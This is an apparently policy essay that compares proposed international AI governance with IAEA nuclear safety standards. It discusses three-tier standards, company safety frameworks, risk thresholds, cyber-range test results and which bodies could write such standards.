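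The proposal is modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering. None of the three is backed by a treaty like the NPT. The first two also give the IAEA's transport rules their legal force.

Trager's group looks to aviation, shipping and finance, but I think its plan is closer than Belfield's to how the IAEA handles safety. The IAEA's regulatory review missions also look at the national regulator. They end in recommendations, though, whereas under Trager's plan a country can fail to get a certificate.

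Trager's group suggests a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed agreements. That is a twentieth of the computing power Belfield gives for GPT-4. Other proposals in the review would set the threshold at levels from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. One proposal would have states review the threshold at least once a year, and some researchers want a review every couple of months, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given model. The threshold would therefore have to be in a document that is much easier to change than SF-1.

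Scholefield and colleagues propose a binding treaty that would set a threshold and, above it, require audits of models, information security and company governance. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would give the institutes more power over AI companies than the IAEA has over reactor operators.

### OpenAI's proposals in 2026

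OpenAI returned to the idea in May 2026, with more emphasis on standards, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, talked about building a global body that might include China. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported that the body could resemble the IAEA, but described the agency's safety standards as a means of preventing the spread of weapons, which is the purpose of its safeguards.

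In July Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he cited aviation safety rules, financial standards and the IAEA as models, and that the forum could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs". He argued that rival powers had governed dangerous technologies together before. In the same month Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, opposed global control of AI. His objection does not necessarily apply to safety standards like the IAEA's, which leave control with national governments.

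OpenAI published a fuller proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September. It calls for a mechanism to make national and international standards for frontier AI complement each other, and for common ways to measure and report incidents. *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks* (Curi, 2026) explains that AI safety institutes around the world would help set the standards through a centre in the US Commerce Department. The incident standards would cover problems that developers find in testing as well as those that occur after release. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the plan as a coalition led by the United States.

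Legal force would presumably come from national law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published earlier that month, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States and promised to support state laws until Congress acted. Shared standards combined with binding national rules are quite close to the IAEA pattern, and closer than the powerful inspectorate OpenAI wanted in 2023, although Curi does not mention tiers.

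The drafting would be very different, though. Every IAEA member state has a say in a draft standard, whereas OpenAI would give one country's government the central role. China may well object to that, for much the same reason the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan.

On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive also urged countries to cooperate on safety standards (Slashdot, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Altman's principle would be hard to turn into a requirement, since even nuclear regulators accept a small risk of core damage.

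In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further, offering a starting point for shared safety standards and supporting limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The IAEA's standards contain no such limit on the technology itself.

### What governments and the UN have proposed

Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI, a treaty that would bind the states that ratify it to general duties and leave the details to later agreements. This layered structure resembles the relationship between the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the IAEA standards. For AI, states would still have to decide who writes the details.

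In November, Guterres called for safeguards on AI within a year. Governments could perhaps agree on a short list of principles in that time, but not on detailed requirements if they worked at the IAEA's pace.

Britain also wants to start with a broad agreement. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that the country would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 governments would have to negotiate the text, and their agreements are normally political commitments without legal force, like the Vienna Declaration. The compact would serve roughly the same purpose as the IAEA's top tier, and somebody else would need to write the requirements and guides.

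## How well the comparison holds

### Inspections and safety standards

Most critics of an "IAEA for AI" argue against inspections. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that making a nuclear weapon takes special materials such as plutonium, and that inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is software, so they expect verification like the IAEA's to fail. This is an objection to safeguards, but a regulator doesn't have to hunt for hidden copies of a model to apply a safety standard to a company that wants to release it. Afina and Lewis suggest the International Telecommunication Union as one alternative. It is itself a standards body, and they like it partly because it revises its rules at regular conferences.

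Belfield replies that training a model is a tangible process, even if the finished model may be intangible. If past trends continue, the largest training runs of 2030 will use about five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce, so monitors could still track them.

Safety standards are harder to apply once a developer has published a model for anyone to download. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that users can then cheaply remove the model's guardrails by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. The IAEA's first principle gives the prime responsibility for safety to whoever runs a facility, but the developer of a downloadable model can't recall it or switch it off. Standards for such models would therefore have to apply nearly all of their requirements before release.

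Another common criticism is that the IAEA cannot enforce its decisions. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) uses the example of Iran. The agency found Iran in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but could only report it to the UN Security Council. Sanctions eventually led to a deal that took effect in 2016, and the United States left it two years later. This criticism, too, is about safeguards. National regulators enforce safety standards, and they can close a plant without Security Council approval. But Wasil's broader point, that international agreements need continued support from governments, applies to both safeguards and safety standards, as Switzerland found when it tried to amend the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

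Belfield also answers the charge that the IAEA has failed, citing its success in building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. Fukushima would be a stronger argument against the safety standards, because the plant had a severe accident more than fifty years after the agency began publishing them.

### What AI already has at each tier

Governments have already written many AI principles. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a set in 2019, and 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, lists several newer efforts, including a July 2026 agreement among 29 countries to found a World AI Cooperation Organization to promote beneficial, safe and fair AI. These texts overlap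 a good deal, but none has a series of requirements beneath it, as SF-1 does. The IAEA was once in a similar position, with three statements of principle that it took eleven years to merge.

The middle tier is much less complete. The closest thing to a set of requirements is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. By signing its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models commit to assessing and reducing severe risks and to reporting on each model before release. Signing is voluntary, but it lets companies show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. IAEA requirements similarly gain force through national law, but the code covers only one market.

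Elsewhere, companies mostly write their own rules. Sixteen of them promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and many have since published safety frameworks. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) divides the frameworks' contents into risk assessment, risk reduction and governance. The frameworks typically name dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and commit the company to strengthening protections or holding back a release if a model acquires them.

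*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), an Oxford-led paper, compares five of these frameworks with international risk management standards. The frameworks are those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. The main standards used are ISO 31000, a general standard on managing risk; ISO/IEC 23894, its AI counterpart; and ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety.

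The frameworks are weaker on several points. They mostly start from a fixed list of risks, whereas the standards describe a process for finding risks, including unfamiliar ones. The frameworks also rarely justify their thresholds, and it is unclear whether the same level means the same amount of risk for cyberattacks as for biological weapons. They rely heavily on tests of the model without explaining how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm.

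In other respects the companies were ahead. Some frameworks provide for incident reporting and outside testing, which the general standards hardly cover. Anthropic and Microsoft run a quick initial test and follow it with a deeper one if the result is worrying. The comparison covers only what the companies have written down, and they may do more in private.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave company frameworks low scores against criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no standardised external audits check whether companies follow their frameworks. The biggest difference from the IAEA model is probably that an AI company can rewrite its own requirements, whereas a reactor operator has to satisfy a regulator.

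Many documents might serve as guides, although not all of them belong in the bottom tier. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, has 38 controls, and companies can be certified against it. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), it governs how an organisation runs its processes and leaves others to define unacceptable risk. That makes it more like the IAEA's requirements on leadership and management than like a Safety Guide. The risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance and is closer in form to a Safety Guide.

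Standards differ even in how they define "risk". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts ISO 31000, which defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, with Guide 51, which defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore follow ISO 31000 while focusing mainly on risks to its profits.

Government methods for testing AI come closest to the IAEA's guides. A network of national AI institutes first met in November 2024 and published points of consensus on automated testing in February 2026. Nuclear engineering may have more to offer, including fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. This method has its own international standard, but Ziosi and colleagues found that researchers had hardly explored its use for frontier AI.

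### Illustration: three tiers for one danger

Suppose states adopted these three texts, which are invented:

1. **Principle.** Developers and governments must make all practical efforts to prevent severe accidents and attacks involving frontier AI, and to limit their effects.
2. **Requirement.** Before releasing a frontier model, the developer shall submit a safety case covering each danger on an agreed list, and shall not release the model until the regulatory body is satisfied.
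3. **Guide.** To find out whether a model can attack a well-defended computer network without human help, the developer should test it repeatedly, with its safeguards switched off, on a simulated network that has no deliberately planted way in.

A developer could satisfy the requirement by arguing either that the model is incapable of such an attack, or that it is capable but safeguards will stop people from using it for one.

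For the first argument, the guide would have to specify how many tests are enough. Ten failures in a row would be weak evidence, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row about once in twenty (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). To rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 300 failures in a row, assuming the runs are independent.

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a test much like the one in the invented guide, using a simulated network for practising attacks (a cyber range). Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, which a frontier developer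 could easily afford.

After a result like that, OpenAI could not argue that the model was incapable. It would have to show that its safeguards worked, and the regulator would need a second guide on how to test them. The institute's result doesn't show whether they work, because the institute switched them off for its test. A developer could also use an equally demanding test of its own, as the IAEA's guides allow.

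### AI has no unit like radiation dose

Radiation protection can set limits in millisieverts, but AI has no agreed measure that covers a cyberattack, an epidemic and a loss of control over an AI system. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries often limit the probability of a bad outcome. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

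Koessler and colleagues would like AI companies to set similar limits, but they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for release decisions. They propose using the risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds, which are easier to test.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator will tolerate one extra successful attack per century because of a model, or 0.01 a year. It expects 50 serious attempts a year, and safeguards prevent the model from helping with 99% of them, which leaves 0.5 assisted attempts a year. The model may then raise an attacker's chance of success by at most two percentage points (0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02). If the safeguards prevent help with only 90% of attempts, the limit falls to 0.2 percentage points.

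The risk estimate changes tenfold depending on a guess about safeguards, and the number of attempts is just as uncertain. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues recognise this problem and consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limits.

Companies have mostly adopted the capability half of the proposal. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noted that there was no consensus on an acceptable level of risk, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that company frameworks still typically lacked explicit numerical risk thresholds. OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold, for instance, describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, but it doesn't include a probability of harm.

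Nuclear safety also relies on proxies for harm, such as core damage, which can occur without hurting anyone outside the plant. US nuclear regulators also use risk limits indirectly, to work out which safety measures are adequate. The comparison still makes AI tests look somewhat better than they are, because nuclear analysts can go on to estimate the health effects of core damage. Nobody has a comparably tested way to estimate the expected damage from an AI model's score on a hacking test.

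### Standards are slow and AI is fast

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute reported that a newer version then completed an attack on a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. By December, two OpenAI models had completed one on the institute's hardest network, Zero Energy.

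Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and both models solved it the first time the institute tested them. Constantin quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". The network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, which made the task easier. Even so, an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt.

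An IAEA guide takes at least 28 months to produce. ISO normally revises its standards every five years, although a committee can start sooner. A guide that named a particular test network would probably be useless by the time it was published.

Separating the tiers solves much of this problem. The events between April and December would have required harder tests, but no change to the principle or the requirement in the illustration. The EU's AI Act instead puts a computing threshold of 10^25 operations for models presumed to pose systemic risk in the law itself, so lawmakers also had to give the European Commission power to update the figure.

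But the lowest tier would have to move much faster than it does at the IAEA. The national institutes' network took about 15 months from its first meeting to reach points of consensus on testing, which is shorter than 28 months but still longer than the whole sequence of hacking results. Guides could last longer if they described what a good test needs, such as realistic defences and enough runs, and let the institutes choose the test network. They could also cover what developers should do when a model passes every available test. A cautious developer would treat the model as dangerous until somebody builds a harder test.

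### Many countries lack a regulator that could use the standards

The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on their readiness to govern frontier AI, using public information up to August 2026. Sixteen had fairly stable arrangements for setting standards, but only seven had them for the organisation and resources needed to carry out those standards, six for reporting incidents, and about a fifth for controlling risks at deployment. The sample was not meant to represent the world, and actual readiness could be lower because public documents may make a regulator look more capable than it is.

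Not every country needs to be able to assess a frontier model. Belfield expects regulation to focus on five to ten companies, and the countries where they are based could do most of the technical work. Other countries could use the results, much as a country without nuclear power doesn't need experts in reactor design. They would still need staff to deal with incidents, because people everywhere use the models. They would also need a way to judge the quality of the original assessments, and peer reviews like the IAEA's could help with this.

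The countries that host the companies also need stronger regulators. The requirement in the illustration assumes a regulatory body that can both test and license models. The UK's institute can test a model as thoroughly as anyone, but it has no power to license one.

### States disagree about the risk

The IAEA's founders had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima, but the danger from AI has been disputed. In 2023 Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk, and a year later Wasil still found much debate about whether, when and how serious threats might arise. This difference does matter for safety standards, since governments are unlikely to impose costly requirements against a danger they don't believe in.

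Belfield replies that the main powers already agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will provide evidence on the rest. Testing has largely provided that evidence for hacking, and after the Zero Energy results Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences. It has not yet done so for loss of control over AI systems, and the World Internet Conference considers the conditions that could trigger such a catastrophe insufficiently understood.

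States may be able to agree on precautions anyway. The same report, whose leaders work in Beijing and Cambridge, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the ability to shut systems down. Western companies' frameworks contain much the same ideas. Radiation dose limits also rest partly on an agreed assumption. Agreement will be harder when a precaution means giving up a profitable model, and governments can't determine from a test result how much risk to accept.

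### Speed or legitimacy

Who writes the standards affects how quickly they appear and who accepts them. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) rates three possible groups, based on Fort's own judgement.

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (the United States and like-minded partners) | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
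| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The ISO/IEC committee on AI, with members from all over the world | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work inside |

Fort rates the ISO/IEC committee low on expertise because its members are mostly general standards bodies, and suggests that AI safety institutes could advise them. The Seoul signatories could also draft a standard in parallel with the committee's work and then submit it to the committee.

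All three routes have changed since Fort wrote. The national institutes have published their points of consensus and tested models jointly, so the small group is producing at least the beginnings of guides. China had no formal AI safety institute in August 2024, but American and British institutes now have a more obvious counterpart in the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which helped write the World Internet Conference report. At the global level, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026, and a UN scientific panel issued a preliminary report.

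The new organisation in Shanghai doesn't fit any of Fort's groups. It is intergovernmental, like the IAEA, and its 29 founding members outnumber the countries that backed the Seoul Declaration. OpenAI has proposed a separate coalition led by the United States. If each body wrote its own requirements, companies could face two incompatible sets.

Countries on both sides of that divide could probably adopt the same guides fairly easily, since a good hacking test works equally well in Beijing and London. Thresholds are harder. Fort would have the Seoul signatories set them because like-minded countries can agree faster, but every other country would then live with a level of risk it had no part in choosing.
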